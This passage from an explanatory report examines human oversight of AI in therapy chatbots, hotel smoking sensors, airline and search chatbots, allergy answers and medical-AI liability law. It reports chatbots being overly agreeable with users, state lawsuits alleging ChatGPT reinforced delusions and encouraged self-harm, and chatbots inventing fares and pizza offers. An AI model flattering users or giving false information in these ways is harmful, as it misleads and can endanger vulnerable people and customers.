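Full monitoring would take about a tenth of the staff time that therapy would, but it would still need more than four full-time people for a group that now has one provider. That would be very expensive for a company competing with apps that employ nobody to read messages.

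Software could save staff time by picking out the conversations they should read. One person could then handle the 26 hours of contacts, as long as the software found the right cases. It would miss some, as fall sensors do, and an indirect remark about suicide is probably harder to detect than a fall. A service also needs someone on duty at night, when Therabot's users were sometimes most active. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff even if there are no incidents, so a large service could afford this far more easily than a small one.

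Therabot is still not on sale. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that it is in beta testing, with more trials under way or planned, and that Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the paper's first author, have founded a company to release it. Valley News (2026) reports that two unrelated products called Therabot are already available.

### Why good answers didn't help the people who asked

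If nobody monitors the conversation, only the user can review the chatbot's advice. A University of Oxford team tested how well members of the public do this with physical symptoms. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. In one, a young man had a severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used any source they liked.

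The models did well when researchers tested them without human users. But the people who used them made no better decisions than those who relied on online searches or their own judgement. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons:

- Users often didn't know which facts the model needed.
- Small differences in how they asked a question produced very different answers.
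- Answers mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell which was which.

Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some people misunderstood the chatbot or ignored it.

A model tested on a complete scenario gets all the relevant facts at once, but a real user may leave some out. Someone with a headache might mention drinking but not how suddenly the pain began. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has the facts, users supply enough of them 75% of the time, and users then act on the right part of the answer 75% of the time. If all three have to go well, only about 53% of users make the right decision. If the model were always right when it had the facts, this would rise to only about 56%.

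The patient is free to reject the chatbot's advice and can take as long as she likes to decide, but she lacks the knowledge to judge it well. Australia's home care assessors are in the opposite position, because they may see that a result is wrong but can't change it. The patient is also the chatbot's main source of information, so if she leaves something out, she is unlikely to notice that the answer doesn't account for it.

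Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. Individual answers can be, but the study found only that chatbots were no better than the usual methods, not that they made decisions worse. The participants were also imagining symptoms rather than feeling them, and the models date from 2024. Newer models might ask better follow-up questions, which would help more than extra medical knowledge, but this would need testing with real users.

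Patients find it even harder to review a chatbot's replies when the subject is their mental health. Heinz says that language models tend to be too agreeable. Someone convinced that her friends despise her may find a reply that agrees more believable than one that questions the belief, and she has no doctor-written scenario to check either reply against.

### Where wellness ends and treatment begins

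The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains. What the maker claims therefore matters a great deal:

| Claim | The FDA's position | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
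| The app helps people relax or manage stress | Not a device, if low risk | None |
| Healthy habits that the app encourages may lower the risk of a chronic disease | May be a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce its rules if the risk is low | None |
| The app treats an anxiety disorder | A medical device | The FDA reviews it and may allow it only on prescription |

Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* gives the first and third claims as examples and also lists help with weight-loss goals as a wellness claim. Much of what Tessa told Maxwell would fit that category.

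Two companies could sell nearly identical chatbots, one marketed for stress and the other for anxiety disorders, and only the second would need authorisation. A person with an anxiety disorder can download either. The rules give companies a reason to make weaker claims about a chatbot, which may not change how it responds when a user describes a panic attack.

The low-risk requirement could close this gap. A product fails it if the technology may endanger people without specific regulatory controls, and this seems true of a chatbot that suicidal people will probably use. But the FDA's January 2026 guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that developers and consumers can't always tell how these products are classified.

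In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing it and to agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. For a version that worked without a clinician, they thought trials might have to show that it did as well as one with human involvement. They also doubted that waiting lists, which the Therabot researchers used, were ideal for comparison. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, which people already use.

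The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by late September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), which a wellness app published. In an August discussion paper, the agency proposed judging generative AI devices by their clinical significance and how autonomously they act. The paper sets no rules, as National Law Review stresses in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve Therabot, because the agency is used to products that stay the same.

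### What Illinois allows

Illinois regulates the therapy rather than the device. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, sets different rules for different tasks:

| Task | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | AI may do it, and the licensed professional takes full responsibility |
| Keeping therapy notes and finding referrals | The same, plus the client's written consent if AI is used with a recorded or transcribed session |
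| Tracking progress in anonymised data | A licensed professional reviews the analysis |
| Recommending therapy or drafting a treatment plan | A licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Talking with clients therapeutically, making independent therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions | A professional may not let AI do this at all |

Nobody may offer therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes this as a complete ban on AI for behavioural health. That description is too broad, since therapists can still have AI write their notes.

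The Act is less clear about ChatGPT. Its definition of therapy includes services to "improve" someone's mental health, which could cover a long conversation about grief. But it exempts public self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, and a court might have to decide whether an interactive chatbot counts as self-help material. The most likely reading is that general-purpose chatbots remain legal as long as nobody markets them as therapists.

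The Act probably prevents companies from offering the public a chatbot like Therabot, even if clinicians read the conversations, because the AI itself talks to clients. But people can discuss the same problems with a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician monitors.

Other states have set different limits. Colorado lets AI take part in therapy if the provider, the client and the AI all interact in real time, and exempts supervised research, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders* (2026). Valley News reports that patients in Vermont can receive mental health advice written by AI only after a licensed professional has checked it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, and it could work for a weekly exercise plan. But someone having a panic attack at night would have to wait until a professional was free, which would defeat the purpose of a chatbot.

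### The case for letting people use them

Therapists are in short supply, and many people who would use these tools don't have one. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by Valley News, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients, and more than a third accepted no insurance. In the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *What research actually shows about AI therapy with Dr. Nick Jacobson*, Jacobson, who has a company to promote, says that even the best-resourced parts of the country have only about 35 providers per 100,000 people. If a third of those people have a mental health disorder in a given year, there are roughly 950 people with a disorder for each provider.

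Nearly three-quarters of the people who used Therabot in the trial were receiving no other treatment. For them, a waiting list is a realistic comparison, even if it has faults as a scientific control.

Requiring review also takes time from clinicians, who are in short supply. California's SB 903 would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI. Opponents objected that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on routine activity, according to Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad on 30 September 2026 but invited a narrower one.

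Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience, thinks constant access to a chatbot may itself do harm. He makes himself available between sessions only for emergencies, because patients can come to depend on having someone to ask. He also relies on observing how patients behave, which isn't possible through a text chatbot. Heinz says some participants in the Therabot trial seemed disappointed when it ended, which gives some support to Candido's worry about constant access.

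The argument that chatbots improve access to care is strong for a chatbot that has helped people in a trial and has staff ready to step in. It is much weaker for an untested chatbot, because being available at any hour doesn't make it a treatment. Illinois's law restricts the tested, staffed kind more than the untested kind. A narrower law could let a company offer AI therapy if it had run a randomised trial, kept trained staff on call at all hours, and published how often they had to intervene.

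### The states' suits against OpenAI

Several young people have died by suicide after talking with chatbots. Chatlani reports that parents described the deaths of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, at a US Senate hearing in September 2025. Such testimony can't establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death, but it made the lack of any human oversight a political issue.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to win users' trust by being agreeable. They say this can lead it to reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They want penalties, damages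 and court orders to change how ChatGPT deals with young users. No court has ruled on the allegations.

According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving its safeguards, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. The company also wants to work with states on realistic policies for the whole industry.

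Because the suits rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, the states don't have to show that ChatGPT is a medical device or a therapist. The suits could therefore apply to the general-purpose chatbots that the FDA and Illinois largely don't regulate. But a court can act only after people have been hurt, and the safeguards OpenAI mentions leave much of the checking to families. Parental controls may help a 14-year-old whose parents use them, but they don't help a depressed adult who lives alone.

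## Automated charges and answers in hotels and travel

Unlike a person who confides in a chatbot at night, hotel guests have someone to complain to when software makes a mistake. But they depend on the hotel. A guest sleeps in a room she hasn't inspected, eats food she didn't see anyone cook, and leaves her card details at the desk.

Most mistakes in hotels and travel cost money and can be corrected with a refund. The reviewer is usually a receptionist, waiter or manager, who has no professional licence to lose. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the guest has to rely on consumer law and her card company, because hotel staff don't owe her the professional duty that a doctor owes a patient.

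### What a smoking sensor measures

In 2025, guests at several US hotels complained of fees of about $300 to $570 for smoking in rooms where they said nobody had smoked. The hotels relied on air sensors. Hospitality Upgrade (2024), a trade publication, describes two kinds. One measures particles and chemical vapours, and software checks whether their levels change in a pattern typical of tobacco, marijuana or vaping. The other reacts to particular molecules, such as nicotine, so other substances should be less likely to set it off.

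Many of the complaints involve sensors from the company Rest. According to Consumers' Checkbook, Rest says its "field-tested algorithm" precisely identifies tobacco, marijuana and nicotine products. WHDH, a Boston television station, reports that steam, aerosols and cooking fumes can set off some types of sensor. The consumer advocate Couch-Friedman (2026) found that in nearly all the cases she reviewed, guests had used hair products, often hair spray with a heated styling tool. One hotel charged $566 to a woman who had styled her hair into a standing mohawk with egg whites, hair spray, gel, a blow dryer and a flat iron.

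Rest disputes this. Its printed reports rule out hair spray as a cause, and the company said humidifiers and hair dryers are not typically associated with alerts, according to ABC15's *Phoenix hotel guests fight $500 smoking fees*. Hospitality Upgrade concluded there was no good data on false alarms. One manufacturer admitted that the only way to compare products was to put them in the same room and try things that might trigger them.

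*Smart Vape Detection in Schools for Mitigating Student E-Cigarette Use* (Sharon, Morawska and Burton, 2026) reports on particle sensors used for 18 months in 37 toilets and changing rooms at an Australian school. The sensors couldn't chemically distinguish vape from other particles, and smoke from a controlled burn nearby set off false alerts every five minutes. The researchers didn't measure how often alerts were false, and the school's sensors used simple thresholds, so the results may not apply to hotel devices. The school treated an alert as a reason to investigate, and staff checked corridor cameras and interviewed students before disciplining anyone.

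Even a perfect smoke detector can't show who smoked, because smoke can drift in from next door or linger from the previous guest. The Venetian in Las Vegas charged $566.90 to Darus and Amanda Turner, who had just walked back to their room through a smoky casino.

### Whether anyone inspected the room

In several of Couch-Friedman's cases, nobody inspected the room. At The Strat in Las Vegas, the general manager refused a couple's demand for an immediate inspection. The Kimpton Palladian in Seattle charged a guest $500 two days after he left, without having inspected his room.

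The industry itself recommends better practice than this. *Steps for Receiving and Responding to Smoking Alerts*, from FreshAir, another sensor maker, describes prompt inspection as best practice. A manager at the Kimpton Theta in New York told the travel blogger joeheg that the hotel would never charge a guest "without verifying clear evidence" (*Hotels Have A Sneaky New Fee*, 2025).

However, hotels can also connect smoking sensors to their billing software and charge guests automatically. Rest advertises "efficient automated processing of smoking violations" through Oracle's hotel system, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Based Rest, Newly Rebranded from NoiseAware, Lands Its Smoking Detection Solution*. Some products let hotels exempt valued customers such as casino high rollers, but deciding whom to exempt doesn't involve judging whether a guest smoked.

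An inspection is useful only if it happens quickly. Someone who knocks within ten minutes may find a cigarette end or a hot curling iron, but two days later both are gone. Inspection works less well for vaping, which leaves little smell, so a fresh-smelling room doesn't prove that the guest didn't vape.

### How guests contested the fee

Couch-Friedman, Consumers' Checkbook and WHDH describe most of these disputes. Johnny Jet, a travel site, adds how quickly one hotel responded to bad publicity.

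| Guest and hotel | Fee | What the guest tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wilhams, The Strat | $396 | Medical records, after the husband's cancer treatment | Refund once Couch-Friedman reached executives |
| Joseph Tincher, Kimpton Palladian | $500 | Offer of a nicotine test, then a card dispute | Lost the dispute and the appeal; a new manager refunded him |
| The Hastys, Home2 Suites, Philadelphia | $300 | Photos showing them elsewhere at the time of the alert | Refund after Couch-Friedman intervened |
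| The Turners, the Venetian | $566.90 | Urine tests that found no nicotine | Hotel refused; their bank refunded them |
| Zach Griff, The Pell, near Newport | $500 | A video that went viral | Manager phoned within two hours and later promised a refund |
| Michelle Rogge, a hotel in Boston's Seaport | $500 | Denial at checkout | No refund, though the hotel stopped using the sensors |

Publicity and access to executives seem to have mattered more than evidence. Tincher's hotel turned down his offer of a nicotine test, then won the card dispute by submitting the sensor's report. Couch-Friedman found that guests nearly always lost such disputes once the hotel sent in a report, although Consumers' Checkbook tells guests they have a good chance of winning.

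These cases can't show how often the sensors are wrong. Guests with good evidence and persistence are most likely to reach a journalist, and some people who deny smoking did smoke. A doctor's note shows that someone is generally a non-smoker, but not whether they smoked that night. The Hastys' photos are stronger evidence, although hotel managers told Couch-Friedman that sensors sometimes alert late.

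Hotels and Rest each referred questions to the other. The Palladian's first manager defended the charge by saying the vendor had confirmed the reading. The group that runs the Philadelphia hotel refunded the Hastys but forwarded questions about reliability to Rest. Rest replied that it only provides data, that hotels are solely responsible for interpreting it, and that they should use discretion. But the printed report the receptionist receives from Rest reads, "The data indicates that smoking occurred during this period," so she could reasonably conclude that the data needs no further interpretation.

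### What a false alarm costs the hotel

Unlike false fall alerts, which waste care workers' time, a false smoking alert costs the hotel almost nothing and may earn it $500, so staff have little reason to question it.

Rest, one of the makers, has advertised an 84-fold increase in revenue from smoking fees, worth up to $1,200 per room a year, according to joeheg. Its competitor Wynd promises $2,500 to $5,000. Some vendors will take a percentage of the fees instead of a fixed price, which gives them an incentive like that of the companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot.

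Vendors estimate that guests smoke on about 0.6% to 1% of occupied room nights. At the 1% rate, charging $500 for each of those nights would bring in about $1,800 a year from a room that was always occupied. Some hotels charge more or have more smokers, and Wynd may be counting other benefits. Still, a typical hotel that treated Wynd's figure as a target would probably have to charge people who hadn't smoked.

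Wynd also claims more than 99% accuracy, but inspections are still needed because a sensor that accurate can give more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose guests smoke on 60 of 10,000 room nights and the sensor catches all 60. If it also gives a false alert on 1% of the other nights, that adds 99 false alerts, and only 38% of the fees would be justified. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten false alerts, and 86% of the fees would be justified. Nobody has published data showing which rate is closer to the truth. In a full 200-room hotel, even the worse sensor would produce only about three alerts a day, few enough for staff to check each one.

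Hotels have good reason to charge guests who smoke. A study supplied by FreshAir put the average cost of a smoking incident at $1,157, mostly from business lost to bad reviews, while hotels recovered only $145 in fees.

Consumer law has helped mainly with disclosure. Since May 2025 a US rule has required hotels to disclose fees before guests pay, according to Islands' *The 5 Most Ridiculous Fees To Turn Up On A Hotel Bill*. Disclosure helps guests who didn't know about the smoking fee, but not those who are charged it when they didn't smoke.

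### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada also tried to avoid responsibility for what its software told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the attempt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not receive it.

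In February 2023 an employee looked at Moffatt's screenshot, admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay, even though its employee had found the error.

The airline told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link, and that its contract terms protected it. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

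Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. This required a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five:

- The airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate.
- The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there.
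- The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another, and customers shouldn't have to check one against the other.
- Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The contract argument failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. (The fares and taxes he lists actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two small arithmetic slips seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

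A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't settle how much testing counts as reasonable care. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) draws a similar lesson from a later German ruling, and warns that companies may not be able to shift all responsibility to a chatbot's developer.

The same reasoning would presumably stop a hotel from blaming Rest for a wrongful charge. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the guest would have a harder case because the guest would have to show that a sensor reading is wrong, and the hotel holds the data.

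Holding the deployer responsible also doesn't help when the business never deployed the AI. In August 2025, Google's AI invented special offers at Stefanina's, a family-owned pizzeria, and the restaurant's employees had to deal with customers who expected them, according to PMQ. Stefanina's could refuse to honour the offers, but if the AI had told a customer with a nut allergy that a pizza contained no nuts, the staff would have needed to find out before she ate it.

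### Answers about food allergies

Food allergy is the part of hospitality where an AI's mistake can be as serious as one in medicine, because a severe reaction can kill a guest. Nobody appears to have documented a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI's answer about ingredients harmed a guest. This is only slightly reassuring, because after a reaction people would probably blame the kitchen without asking where the guest got her information.

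In the UK, food businesses must tell customers about 14 allergens, including peanuts, milk and sesame, when they use them as ingredients or processing aids. The Food Standards Agency's *Allergen Information for Non-Prepacked Foods Best Practice* recommends written information backed up by a conversation. The law lets businesses provide the information by any means, as long as a sign tells customers if they will get it verbally. A restaurant could therefore perhaps meet the legal minimum with a chatbot that was always accurate, but it would fall short of best practice if guests never spoke to anyone. Even without AI, only 14 of the 51 businesses that responded to a Food Standards Agency consultation gave both written and verbal information.

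The conversation matters because the kitchen staff also need information from the guest. A chatbot might correctly tell her that a curry contains no peanuts, but if nobody tells the cook about her allergy, he may garnish it with peanuts.

The agency's guidance is about allergen information in general, not AI. Applied to an AI answer, it suggests that a staff member should confirm four things before the guest relies on it:

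1. What the guest must avoid, including anything outside the 14 allergens, and whether traces are dangerous for her.
2. What is in the dish today, including substitutions and the ingredients of bought-in products such as sauces.
3. Whether the food could have touched the allergen, for example in a shared fryer.
4. That the cook knows about the allergy and can prepare the dish safely.

If she can't confirm all four, she should tell the guest so and not call the dish safe.

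She also needs a source other than the one the AI used. Suppose a restaurant switches to a curry paste that contains shrimp, but nobody updates the recipe database. The AI reports that the curry contains no shellfish, and the waiter finds the same wrong answer in the same database. The waiter could catch the mistake only by reading the label on the jar or asking a cook who has read it.

Checking every answer this way could be slow on a busy evening, but not every answer needs it. A guest with a nut allergy who is wrongly told that a dish contains nuts will order something else, but if she is wrongly told that it is free of nuts, she may end up in hospital. A restaurant could let the AI give warnings on its own but require a staff member to confirm any answer that a dish is safe, much as UnitedHealth says its coordinators may extend cover but only a physician may end it. The AI would have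 to make clear that its warnings might be incomplete, because a guest told only that a cake contains milk may assume that it contains no nuts.

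## Who is held responsible when supervised AI causes harm

Air Canada's customer knew whom to sue because only the airline was responsible for its chatbot. When a doctor checks the AI's output, an injured patient might sue the doctor, the hospital that bought the software or the company that developed it, and each can blame the other two. A World Health Organization survey published in 2025 found that only four of 50 member states in Europe had standards on who is liable when AI causes harm, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

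### One missed bleed and three possible defendants

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a headache after a fall. An AI tool reads her brain scan as normal. A radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and clears it, and the hospital sends her home. The tool and the radiologist have both missed a small bleed, which grows overnight and leaves her disabled.

| Defendant | Claim | What she must prove | Likely defence |
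|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | A competent radiologist would have found the bleed, and finding it would probably have prevented the disability | Other competent radiologists would have cleared the scan too |
| Hospital | Its employee's negligence, or its own in choosing the tool, training staff or monitoring results | The radiologist was negligent, or a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and prevented the harm | The tool had approval, and staff followed the instructions |
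| Developer | Defective product | The tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the harm | Every such tool misses some bleeds, and the radiologist should have caught this one |

A wrong diagnosis isn't negligent in itself. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains the English tests. Under the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The Bolitho case of 1997 added that this opinion must be logically defensible. So the woman can't win just by pointing to the bleed on the scan. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the radiologist cleared it after a ten-second glance. Showing that colleagues do the same wouldn't help the radiologist much if nobody could give a good reason for the practice.

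An otherwise strong claim can fail on causation. If prompt surgery would have given the woman a 45% chance of recovery, her claim would generally fail in England, because she would probably have been disabled even with the surgery. Some US states would compensate her for the lost chance.

The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but software isn't an employee, so this kind of claim still depends on showing that the radiologist was careless. A direct claim against the hospital is about its own decisions months earlier. It may have bought a tool that nobody had tested on its type of scanner, or scheduled too many scans for anyone to check properly. These may well be the real causes of the missed bleed, but the claimant would need purchasing records, rotas and audits to prove it. In England an NHS hospital normally pays the damages for its employed doctors, so the radiologist may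 lose no money but still face a complaint to her professional regulator.

A single missed bleed is weak evidence against the developer, because even a well-tested tool makes mistakes. The hospital's records could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the developer promised that the tool would detect 95% of bleeds, and the records show that it missed nine of the last 60. A tool that really detected 95% would miss at least nine out of 60 only about 0.3% of the time. But the hospital might still be at fault if the tool works as promised elsewhere and fails there because of an unusual scanner.

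Contracts can then move the cost to someone less responsible. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece on US practice, describes how vendors of AI that drafts records usually disclaim responsibility, while clinicians review and sign the records. Contracts can also cap what a developer owes its customer. If the woman wins €2 million from the hospital and the cap is the €100,000 annual fee, the hospital bears at least €1.9 million even if the software was mostly to blame.

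### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Now suppose that the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag. The scan, her reading of it and the woman's injury are the same as in the first version, but there is now a record that the software detected the bleed she missed. She is exposed to liability for rejecting correct advice rather than for following wrong advice.

Berz argues that a doctor doesn't have to follow AI merely because it is more accurate on average. A tool that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform this one, and it may do badly with patients who were rare in its training data. She thinks a duty to follow it can arise only if three conditions hold:

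- The tool has regulatory approval and suits this patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the NHS, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave this result.

Even then, a doctor who rejects the advice isn't automatically negligent, but she needs a clinical reason. General unease about AI wouldn't be enough. A doctor who follows an endorsed tool is normally within reasonable practice, unless she uses it outside its intended scope or ignores symptoms that contradict it.

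The first two conditions make sense, but the third is more doubtful. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. Explanations can also lead people to rely too much on the AI, as Strong and colleagues found. A well-tested tool may be safer to follow than a poorly tested one, even if its explanations are worse. Berz acknowledges that explanations can overwhelm doctors, but would still not require anyone to defer to a result they can't question.

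Records could decide many of these cases. In one English case that Berz discusses, an employer had failed to carry out legally required noise assessments, and the court looked more favourably on the suing worker's evidence as a result. In another, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. So if a hospital deletes the AI's output, the effect on the case will depend largely on whether the hospital had a duty to keep that output.

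A radiologist's best legal protection when she disagrees with an AI is a note explaining why. However, if she has to write a note only when she disagrees, agreeing is both quicker and legally safer. Hospitals could avoid this by having her record her own reading before she sees the AI's.

### What the EU asks of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the two companies or institutions furthest from the scan. Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce, concerns the design of high-risk systems. The developer must supply a system that lets the people overseeing it:

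1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse its output
5. stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

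These duties cover three of the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful oversight. They do not cover the fourth, time, unless a court decides that "support" includes it. A hospital could therefore comply while giving a well-trained radiologist, who has full power to override the tool, only 15 seconds for each scan.

The duty on automation bias also looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between developers and deployers. The developer has to make awareness of the bias possible, but awareness doesn't prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still appears to have led the trained physicians to miss many correct diagnoses.

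None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The brain scan tool falls under the 2028 date, while a system that decides who is eligible for publicly funded care would generally fall under the 2027 date.

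Medical devices might become fully exempt from these duties. The trade association MedTech Europe wanted them to follow only the device rules, but the May 2026 deal kept them under the high-risk requirements (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026). A separate December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules would lift those requirements from medical devices, though the European Commission could bring some back later (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2026). Taylor Wessing expects the argument to continue during that revision (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

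Even if the duties take effect as planned, the woman may never learn that AI read her scan. The Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, but only for systems in the stand-alone category.

### The new EU rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, would help the woman more. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. She doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, only that the tool was defective and caused her injury. Several rules make this easier:

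- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both once she shows that they are likely.
- The developer can't reduce what it owes her because the radiologist also made a mistake.
- No contract can limit what it owes her.

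DataGuidance adds that she doesn't have to explain how the AI works in order to show that proof is excessively difficult.

The rule about the radiologist's mistake matters most for supervised AI. A developer can still argue that its tool was safe when a competent person checked its output. But if the court finds the tool defective, the developer can't require the woman to collect half of her damages from the radiologist.

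The developer can also defend itself by rebutting any of the presumptions, or by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A tool isn't defective merely because a newer version finds more bleeds, but a developer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

A hospital can become a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies a tool or develops one for its own use. This could affect emergency departments, where hospitals often develop their own risk scores without regulation, according to Toro-Tobon.

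The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so a guest wrongly charged for smoking couldn't use it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Under the directive, courts must presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, but the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices won't apply for another 20 months. The woman has three years to sue from when she learns of the harm, the defect and who is liable, but the Act requires logs to be kept for only six months, so hospitals should keep them at least as long as patients can sue.

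The EU has shelved its proposed AI Liability Directive. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) describes the Product Liability Directive as now the primary route to compensation for people harmed by AI. Claims against radiologists and hospitals still depend mainly on each country's negligence law, so some patients who would once have sued the hospital may find it easier to sue the developer.

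### The position in the United States

US malpractice law is mostly state law, and it too compares the doctor with a reasonably competent colleague. Doctors and health systems carry most of the liability, while manufacturers are comparatively protected, according to Medical Economics (2025).

One reason is the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a medical product can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer that tells radiologists its tool misses small bleeds has partly protected itself, whether or not they have time to act on the warning. Some courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product. Utah's agreements with AI prescribing companies don't protect the companies from lawsuits, so these rules still apply.

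Software can also face fewer regulatory checks when a doctor is involved. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance in which it interprets this exemption more broadly. For example, the agency won't enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

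The brain scan tool would still be a device, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis might be exempt. The exemption depends on whether the doctor is able to check the software's reasons, so it can apply even if she has no time to read them. If the software is exempt, she has less to rely on in court, because she can't point to an FDA review to show that trusting it was reasonable.

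A federal rule issued under the Affordable Care Act bars health care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This puts the duty on organisations such as hospitals, which can compare results across many patients, as no single doctor can. But a tool that never receives a patient's race can still miss more bleeds in one racial group. The ban may cover that tool, though it is unclear whether the duty to identify tools does.

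### Whom jurors and the public blame

Few lawsuits over supervised AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested how people might decide them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases. In every version of one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed.

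| What the mock jurors learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
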